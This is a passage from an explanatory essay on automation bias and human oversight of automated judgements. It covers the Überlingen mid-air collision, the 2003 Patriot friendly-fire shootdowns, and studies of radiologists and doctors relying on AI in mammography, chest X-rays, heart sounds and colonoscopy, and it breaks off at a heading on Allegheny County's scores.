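Pilots and air-defence crews often have less than a minute to accept or refuse an automated judgement. They must decide before they know whether it is right, and they can't reverse the decision. In 2002 the crew of an airliner over southern Germany disregarded a correct warning, and 71 people died. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American missile crews acted on wrong classifications and killed three airmen on their own side.

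### Überlingen: climb or descend

Many airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether they are getting too close. It first issues a traffic advisory, a cue to look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

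On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two were flying at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was handling both, and also an airliner on a second radio frequency. He was alone because his employer had for years let one of the two night controllers rest when traffic was light. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed this timeline in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from cockpit recordings, radar and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

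| Seconds to collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | Pilot pushes the nose down as TCAS issues "climb, climb" | TCAS issues "descend, descend" and the captain obeys |
| 33 | Copilot: "It says climb." Instructor: "He is guiding us down." | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction and the instructor acknowledges it | |
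| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 19 | Controller reports traffic to the right at 36,000 feet | |
| 13 | | Crew report a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb". Copilot: "It says climb!" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had noticed the Boeing on their display more than two minutes before the collision, and just before the traffic advisory the commander read out the height difference as zero. They could also see its lights, but BFU points out that nobody can reliably judge another aircraft's height or path on a dark night. They expected to have to manoeuvre, and the controller told them to descend seven seconds before TCAS issued "climb", by which time they had already started down.

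The instructor, who was in command, treated the controller's instruction as better information than the advisory. But the controller had first given it before either advisory existed, and he didn't learn that the Boeing was descending until its crew got through on a busy frequency. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was on their right when it was on their left. According to the TCAS data, it was already 150 to 300 feet below the height he gave. The crew could have checked this on their display. Both aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate, so the height difference shown next to the Boeing's symbol should have stayed close to zero.

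### What the rules told each crew

The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the first advisory sounded, because his copilot had gone to the lavatory. He switched off the autopilot within two seconds of "descend" and reached the required rate of descent in 12 seconds. He had practised such advisories in a simulator a week earlier, and his company's manual told him never to manoeuvre against one.

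The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS in a classroom and practised on the ground, but not in a simulator, and neither had ever followed a real resolution advisory. Their manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and listed the response to "climb" as a recommendation, but elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre against an advisory. Russia's right-of-way rules added another reason to descend, since they required a pilot who noticed an aircraft on the left at the same height to go down. German guidance from 2000 said pilots should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to an advisory. BFU counted the incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

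Russia disagreed with parts of the report. In a dissent included in the appendices, BFU's *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata* (2004), it argued that the crew couldn't climb because the controller had reported traffic above them. That may explain why they kept descending, but not why they refused at first, because the controller's report came 17 seconds after TCAS issued "climb". Switzerland asked for a finding that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. A rough calculation supports this. If the Tupolev had reached a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute as quickly as the Boeing built up its descent, it would have gained about 750 feet by the time their paths crossed, and the Boeing would have lost at least as much.

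### Why the other crew matters

Suppose that each crew can only climb or descend, and let q be the chance that the other crew follows its advisory. A crew that follows its own advisory avoids the other aircraft with probability q, while a crew that does the opposite avoids it with probability 1 − q. Following is therefore safer whenever q is above 50%, almost regardless of which direction looks better from the cockpit.

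Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew could have prevented the accident, because they were on the same frequency and heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend. But if they had climbed in response, and the Tupolev's crew had then obeyed TCAS, both aircraft would have climbed.

A rule that every pilot knows and practises raises q, which makes following the advisory safer for everyone. Code7700, a website for pilots, reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, now agrees that resolution advisories take priority over the controller's instructions. Exceptions are still possible when one crew has more important information. The Tupolev's manual already gave priority to warnings about hitting the ground.

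### The Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object on the radar partly by how it flies and partly by whether it answers a coded radio query known as identification friend or foe (IFF).

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for them. They queried the track and got no reply, so they fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists what went wrong. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery could send the encrypted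 IFF query, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover weapons worldwide, and the descending Tornado met those criteria.

The crew had few ways to check the system's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no wider picture of the aircraft around them. The British inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting was the most useful thing the crew could have done. The inquiry also found that they had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), the Army Research Laboratory psychologist who led the Army's study of the human factors behind the shootdowns, gives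 less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The two figures may start from different events.

Waiting would have gone against the crew's training, which was to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats and taught them little about recognising false alarms. Hawley reports that pre-war tests had revealed classification errors, but that operators' training never included this information. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence, because the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement.

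### The F/A-18 over Iraq

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, units left the system in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so it would fire only after someone had brought a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, a Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and seconds later a second battery reported one too. There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer directing the engagement ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The officer had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its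 pilot, Nathan White.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which summarises the official findings, reports instead that the command centre ordered the launch. Both accounts could be true, since an order to ready the launchers had the same effect as an order to fire. If Hawley is right, the new safeguard contributed to the second shootdown, because the same switch now both readied the launchers and gave consent to fire.

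According to the official summary, the matching reports made people at all three sites increasingly confident. A second report should count for less if it could be wrong for the same reason as the first. Suppose that friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by 4,500 to one, and that a real missile is 500 times (an invented figure) as likely as a friendly aircraft to produce a report. After one report, the chance of a real missile is 10%. After two independent reports it is 98%, but if the same interference caused both, it is still 10%.

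### What changed on Patriot

The Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took them out of the war, since there is often no time to ask permission to shoot at a ballistic missile. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

The Army also added people to oversee firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training much, and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In a test of new software in 2006, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often, for many of the same reasons. British commanders recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every kind of IFF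 failure.

Misidentification remains a risk. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to their carrier and hit one, whose crew survived. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the inquiry blamed a lack of joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship. It also called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. These findings concern people and organisation, so automated judgement may have played a smaller part here than in the Patriot shootdowns.

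### Opposite mistakes

The Tupolev's crew made a false override, while the Patriot crews missed errors by the machine. If missile crews had learned from Überlingen to trust machines more, they would have fired on the Tornado even sooner. If pilots learned from the Patriot cases to trust machines less, more of them might disregard TCAS.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine threatening ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. American Patriot units fired on all nine missiles and on two friendly aircraft. They fired on only one in every 20,500 friendly flights, but two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. Friendly flights so outnumbered missiles that even a very low error rate produced a large share of wrong targets.

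The label on the screen mattered too. Nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were against real ones, while the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile killed two British airmen. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but it is reason to set a separate threshold for each label. Crews also can't hold fire every time. In a mass missile attack, crews who checked each target would be overwhelmed, and Hawley accepts that such attacks call for a high degree of automation.

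A Patriot crew that waited might have seen the Tornado's track change, but waiting was dangerous for the Tupolev's crew, who were already flying the wrong way while they debated the TCAS advisory. TCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots begin to respond within five seconds.

### Attention when little goes wrong

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had been studying a version of this problem since before the war.

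In an experiment published in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to watch for failures in an automated system while doing other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures than the others. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of automation.

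So the participants were able to see the failures, but with other work to do they stopped looking often enough. A simple model separates looking from understanding:

chance of detection = chance of looking in time × chance of recognising the problem

In an invented example, a failure is visible for 10 seconds and the operator glances at the display every 40 seconds, so the chance of looking in time is 25%. If the operator recognises the problem in 80% of those glances, the chance of detection is 20%. Looking twice as often would double that to 40%, while perfect recognition would raise it only to 25%. A clearer display may therefore help little when the operator is busy elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show whether people with only one task would stay efficient through an uneventful night shift.

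*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports another experiment, in which participants did a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the participants without it did better. Aviation Today (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator, and that those relying only on their instruments responded far more often than those with the aid.

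The 2023 aircraft-conflict experiments by Strickland, Loft and colleagues support the finding that people make errors with a faulty aid that they would have avoided alone. This doesn't mean that aids generally make people worse, because the overall effect depends on how often the aid is right, and results from students on a simple simulator may not apply to airline pilots.

### Practice, colleagues and training

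Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that simple practice does not overcome complacency. When an operator has several competing tasks, the automated one is the easiest to neglect, and neglecting a reliable machine rarely has consequences. Even an experienced operator can therefore learn to check it less often after a long run of uneventful shifts.

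A second person doesn't necessarily help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation hadn't flagged, and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. At Überlingen, five men were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The copilot twice pointed out the "climb" advisory, but he was sitting behind the commander and had no official role on that flight.

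Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. In the crew study, however, training about the bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice. It didn't make them less likely to miss problems the machine hadn't flagged, probably because a missing warning gives even a trained person nothing to check. Both Patriot shootdowns began with false classifications on a screen, so the Army's decision to teach operators to question what the screen shows has some experimental support.

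Telling people that they are accountable may achieve less. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried this in airline-style simulations with pilots used to computerised cockpits and found no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

### Looking without seeing

The same pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If the expectation created by a warning can produce false memories, asking operators afterwards is a poor way to find out whether they checked. The finding also helps explain how someone can look at the right instrument and still miss a conflict.

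Psychologists call an operator's grasp of what is going on situation awareness. Hawley, following Endsley, Bolte and Jones, defines it as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado failed at the first of these, because the information that would have identified the aircraft never reached them. The Tupolev's crew had more information. They had seen the Boeing and knew it was at their height, and as the controller repeated his instruction, the navigator said it was going to pass beneath them. That was a reason not to descend, but nobody acted on it. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, commented in the appendices that the crew had enough information before the first advisory to recognise a conflict but had not developed a shared understanding of it.

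The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part, while the automation takes away the daily practice that would have prepared them for it. Patriot followed this pattern. Hawley found that its designers had paid little attention to which functions they were leaving to the operators, or whether anyone could perform them. The Army reduced its crews' training and experience level after the 1991 Gulf War, when the system's apparent success suggested that they needed less skill.

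Hawley recommends training on difficult, ambiguous cases instead of routine drills, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. Simulators can provide some of that practice, but the extreme situations where people most need to intervene are also the hardest to simulate.

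## Doctors reading scans and heart sounds with AI

A radiologist who doubts an AI's mark can look at the scan again, which takes seconds and endangers nobody. Radiologists still read quickly because they have so many scans to read. In screening programmes such as Germany's, they read hundreds of mammograms (breast X-rays) a week, most of them normal, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

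A radiologist first forms an impression of the whole image, then searches it, judges anything suspicious and writes a report. In breast screening, the radiologist is mainly deciding whether to call the woman back for more tests. A radiologist can miss a disease by never looking at the affected area, or by looking at it and not recognising the disease. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* attributes most mistakes on chest scans to these perceptual errors and few to a lack of medical knowledge.

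Hospitals can use AI at several points in reading a scan. Before anyone opens the image, a hospital may use an AI score to decide how many radiologists should read it. The software may show its marks from the start, or only after the radiologist has searched unaided. AI can also act as a separate reader, whose result the radiologists see only after giving their own. This suits programmes where two radiologists already read each mammogram independently and discuss doubtful cases together.

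### Where the eyes go

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 12 breast radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. With AI marks and scores on the screen, the radiologists' AUC, the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. They took about 30 seconds per case with or without AI, but with it they spent a second longer looking at the cancers and looked at less of the breast, 9.5% instead of 11.1%.

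That search is more efficient if the AI has marked the cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied what happens when it hasn't. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader finds) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

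On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, however, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI, up from 21% without it. Some of the marks had low scores, which may have reassured readers about areas that already worried them. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI marked a healthy woman's mammogram with scores of 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something there unaided, but only two did with the AI.

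Both changes mean fewer recalls, and everyone read without AI first, so part of the effect could be that readers were generally less inclined to recall women in the second round. The gaze data don't settle this. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, but we can't tell from that whether they never looked at the cancer or looked and dismissed it.

Marking suspected abnormalities on a scan doesn't always narrow a radiologist's search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) gave three radiologists 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected nodules. The boxes were set to be right on 80% of images with a nodule and 80% of those without. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists found it 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes, but they took 4.9 seconds longer overall and looked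 at more of the lung. All three read with boxes first, so the extra time may partly reflect unfamiliarity.

One of the three readers agreed with the boxes on 95% of images and had almost the same accuracy as the boxes. On the 12 images that had a nodule but no boxes, this reader found two nodules, compared with eight when working alone. Yet the reader did better overall with the boxes, because false alarms fell from 37% of healthy images to 18%.

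### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

Even before today's AI, faulty prompts from detection software led readers to miss cancers that they had read correctly unaided, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). In what is now the most cited experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

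| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

The left-hand figures are for readers given correct advice, not readers working alone, so the table exaggerates how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

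Experience helped here, and wrong advice seems to harm inexperienced doctors most, though they may also benefit most from good advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most. In the paper's own data, however, emergency specialists using AI improved too, gaining 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases of collapsed lung.

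Teaching doctors about AI hasn't removed the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six written cases with a chatbot's suggestions. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. Because all the physicians had the training, the trial can't show whether it helped.

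### Heart sounds and a failing machine

An AI system can also get worse while doctors are relying on it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a system that had been working well starts to malfunction. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. All are described as physicians in the paper, but 18 were final-year medical students.

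The researchers told participants in the instructions that the AI was 96% accurate, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the recommendation before answering. The rest had to answer first and could revise after seeing it, which is a form of cognitive forcing.

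Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so people overrode 58% of its errors. Afterwards, only six of the 48 people mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly.

There is good reason to doubt that answering first helped in this task, and weaker reason to think it did harm. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Based on the published averages and spreads, chance alone would produce a gap that large in one block about 9% of the time, but the two groups' patterns over all four blocks differed significantly.

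Among participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer, the accuracy of first answers stayed stable throughout and was higher than that of final answers in each of the last three blocks. In the last block, every switch to the AI's answer replaced a correct one. Participants' confidence in their first answers had clearly dropped by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

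Deferring to the AI was reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the odds are six to one that the AI is right whenever they disagree. But the doctor should expect to disagree with such an AI on only about two recordings in ten, compared with about eight in ten for an AI that is always wrong. If the AI really were right 96% of the time, eight or more disagreements would occur in fewer than one in 5,000 blocks of ten recordings. Each disagreement looked like the doctor's own mistake, so only the number of disagreements showed that the AI was unreliable. A running count of them on the screen might have helped more than a rule about who answers first.

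Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The doctor and AI together should outperform the AI alone, or at least do no worse than the doctor alone. Their participants met neither standard consistently. In the first block, accepting every recommendation would have scored 90%, but participants averaged 81%, or 1.9 mistakes in ten. The AI made only one mistake in that block, so the rest came from overriding correct recommendations. In the other three blocks, participants did worse than doctors working alone.

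The decline was steep and always came in the same order, so the results may not apply to a system that declines slowly or fluctuates. Schlicker and colleagues also can't separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the wrong recommendations. The participants had no patient in front of them and little information beyond the sound. In a clinic, they would have more clues but would also face fatigue and interruptions.

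### A better machine that didn't help

Doctors can also give too little weight to an accurate AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, including the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI had learned from images alone, so the history was information only the radiologists could have. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

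The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the patient's history brought radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdicts. The AI's predictions gave no significant improvement on average and made readings about 4% slower, although radiologists did take them into account, moving their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved radiologists' readings when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but worsened them when the AI was unsure or when the radiologists themselves had been confident that nothing was there.

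More information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake. They fitted this equation:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (log strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

For a perfect reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the AI's evidence counts only for what it adds to the radiologist's own. The real radiologists had a d close to 1 and a smaller b, so they gave the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same tendency with vaguer, non-numerical AI advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* apparently found it too. The AI in that study gave a high probability to every case of a severely narrowed heart valve. Five cardiologists misdiagnosed about 21% of these cases without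 the AI and only slightly fewer with it.

Underweighting the AI couldn't by itself make the radiologists worse than they were alone, because they would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm came from their second mistake of treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own, when both came from the same X-ray.

### Counting the same shadow twice

In this invented example, 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The X-ray shows a pale patch that is six times as likely with pneumonia as without it. The patient has no cough, which halves the odds. An AI that sees the patch but no other useful evidence reports a probability of 40%.

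| What the radiologist takes into account | Odds | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The patch (× 6) | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| The patch and the absence of a cough (÷ 2) | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| The AI's score as well, correctly (× 1) | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| The AI's score as if it were fresh evidence (× 6) | 18 to 9 | 67% |
| The same, with half weight on the AI (× √6) | 7.3 to 9 | 45% |

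The AI's 40% is correct given the patch, but the radiologist has already counted the patch, so the score should not change the radiologist's estimate. If missing pneumonia is twice as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, the radiologist should order a follow-up when the probability is above a third. At 25%, the radiologist would be right not to order one. Counting the patch twice, or even one and a half times, leads to a needless follow-up. The Patriot crews' two matching reports of a missile that didn't exist raised the same problem.

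The AI's evidence usually overlaps only partly with the radiologist's, so the right multiplier is somewhere between 1 and 6, and the radiologist cannot easily tell where. Telling radiologists to trust the AI less in every case would reduce double-counting, but it would also make them underuse the score when the AI had spotted something new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives the general result that an informative AI can worsen the decisions of people who ignore such overlap.

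The example may also explain why unsure predictions caused the harm. When only 10% of patients have a condition, a prediction of 40% is strong evidence for it, even though it sounds unsure. A radiologist who had looked at the patch and sensibly dismissed it could easily be led to reconsider.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. This holds only while radiologists keep making mistakes in combining the AI's output with their own evidence. In the fitted model, radiologists who combined the two correctly should read many more cases with the AI's help. The radiologists had studied 50 example cases with the AI's output and passed a comprehension test before starting, but longer practice might teach them more.

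### Showing or hiding the AI's doubts

After the 2023 mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested displaying the system's confidence, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Gommers told RSNA that radiologists in the 2025 eye-tracking study seemed to adjust their reading to the AI's level of suspicion. But Agarwal's radiologists saw exact probabilities and still combined them wrongly with their own judgement, so displaying a number isn't enough to ensure that radiologists use it correctly.

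A designer might hide uncertain predictions if they do harm. According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding them reduced the damage from automation bias but increased false negatives. Taib's readers missed more of the unmarked cancers, so showing no output may also influence a reader, who needs to be able to tell whether the system found nothing or was unsure.

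Another option is to show doctors what the AI based its verdict on. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately conflicting AI advice. Automation bias appeared in 36% of the conflicting cases, but in about 17% when the display highlighted the image regions behind the advice.

### A hundred thousand women

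In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, software first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scoring up to 9 and two read those scoring 10, with the AI's marks on the screen.

Sánchez reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The reading workload was 44% lower with AI. If workload means the number of readings, about 12% of examinations in the AI group still got two readers.

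The final results concern interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out an increase of 20% or more, the limit they had set in advance, but doesn't establish a reduction. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

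Adding screen-detected and interval cancers gives about 80 known cancers per 10,000 women with AI and 68 without. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers nearly equal in the two groups. Some of the extra 12 must be cancers that would have surfaced later, which screening is meant to catch early, but others may never have caused trouble. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considered it a good sign that most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but harmless tumours could look much the same. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have done harm).

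*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes two other prospective studies that used different arrangements. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. In South Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists in AI-STREAM found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls. The review gives a pooled figure for all three studies but advises against using it because they were designed to answer different questions.

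### Why the trials look better than the experiments

A trial measures the net effect, so it can show a benefit even if readers sometimes make mistakes by following the AI. Suppose that 80 women in 10,000 have cancer and the AI fails to flag ten of them. If readers' sensitivity on those ten fell from 71% to 39%, they would miss about three more cancers. In MASAI, radiologists using AI found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, a net gain that already accounts for any such misses.

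The experiments included many cases where the AI was wrong, because researchers need enough errors to measure how readers respond. Two-thirds of Taib's cases had cancer, and the AI had missed 35% of those cancers. In screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so an examination without a mark is nearly always healthy. Readers who relax when they see no mark are therefore nearly always right, and they learn from this to stop checking, as people do with other reliable machines.

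Prevalence matters just as much for positive verdicts. Participants in the heart-sound experiment learned that the AI caught 97% of abnormal hearts and correctly cleared 89% of normal ones. Half the recordings were abnormal, so an AI with this record would be right in 90% of its "abnormal" verdicts. If only 5% of patients had an abnormal heart sound, it would be right in 32%. This problem arose in ordinary practice in a British trial of an AI stethoscope, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026). Two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure turned out on further tests not to have it, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*.

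The screening trials also relied less on readers' ability to weigh advice. In MASAI, the AI score determined which examinations a second radiologist read, which would help even if both radiologists ignored the marks the AI put on the screen. Because MASAI combined sorting with marks, it's impossible to tell how much of its benefit came from each. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists read without seeing the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a high AI score could send an examination to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Readers who can't see the AI's result avoid copying its mistakes, and they can't double-count its evidence until the conference.

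Sorting is weakest when a cancer gets a low score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined past mammograms from Norway using the software version from MASAI and a newer one. The older version gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Under MASAI's rule, the other 13% would have gone to a single radiologist who saw a reassuring score, the situation in which Taib's readers did badly. The newer version reduced that share to 6.5%. Both versions also gave the top score to about 45% of the interval cancers, so the software could have drawn attention to many cancers that Norway's radiologists missed.

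### When the AI is switched off

AI may also change how well doctors work without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software that highlights adenomas in real time helps doctors find them. Sánchez reports two randomised trials in which it raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, from 40% to 55% in one and from 20% to 29% in the other.

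Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez also reviews, compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. This is the only direct evidence of lost skill that Sánchez's search identified. The comparison wasn't randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods, for instance if doctors began to choose which ones to examine with AI. The study also doesn't show whether the loss lasts.

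If the drop is real, whether AI improves detection overall depends on how often it is used. Based on the six-point loss and the gains in the two trials, the gains would equal the losses if a hospital used AI in roughly 30% to 40% of its colonoscopies. This estimate is crude because the figures come from different countries and patients. It also leaves out the effect on supervision. A doctor who has become worse at spotting growths unaided is less likely to notice one that the software missed.

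Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making doctors answer first could help preserve their skills, even though it didn't improve accuracy in their experiment. Sánchez proposes that departments regularly test how well their staff do without AI, but says nobody yet knows how often to test or how small a decline the tests could detect.

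## Caseworkers, judges and graders: overriding scores with time to think

Caseworkers, bail judges and teachers rarely have to act within seconds. Some have only a few minutes for each case, but they can still open a file or ask a colleague before deciding. They also often have information that the algorithm lacks. For example, a caller to a child-abuse hotline describes what is happening to a child now, while the algorithm may have only the family's past records. These jobs are useful for studying whether people use such private information well.

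### A fault in Allegheny County's scores

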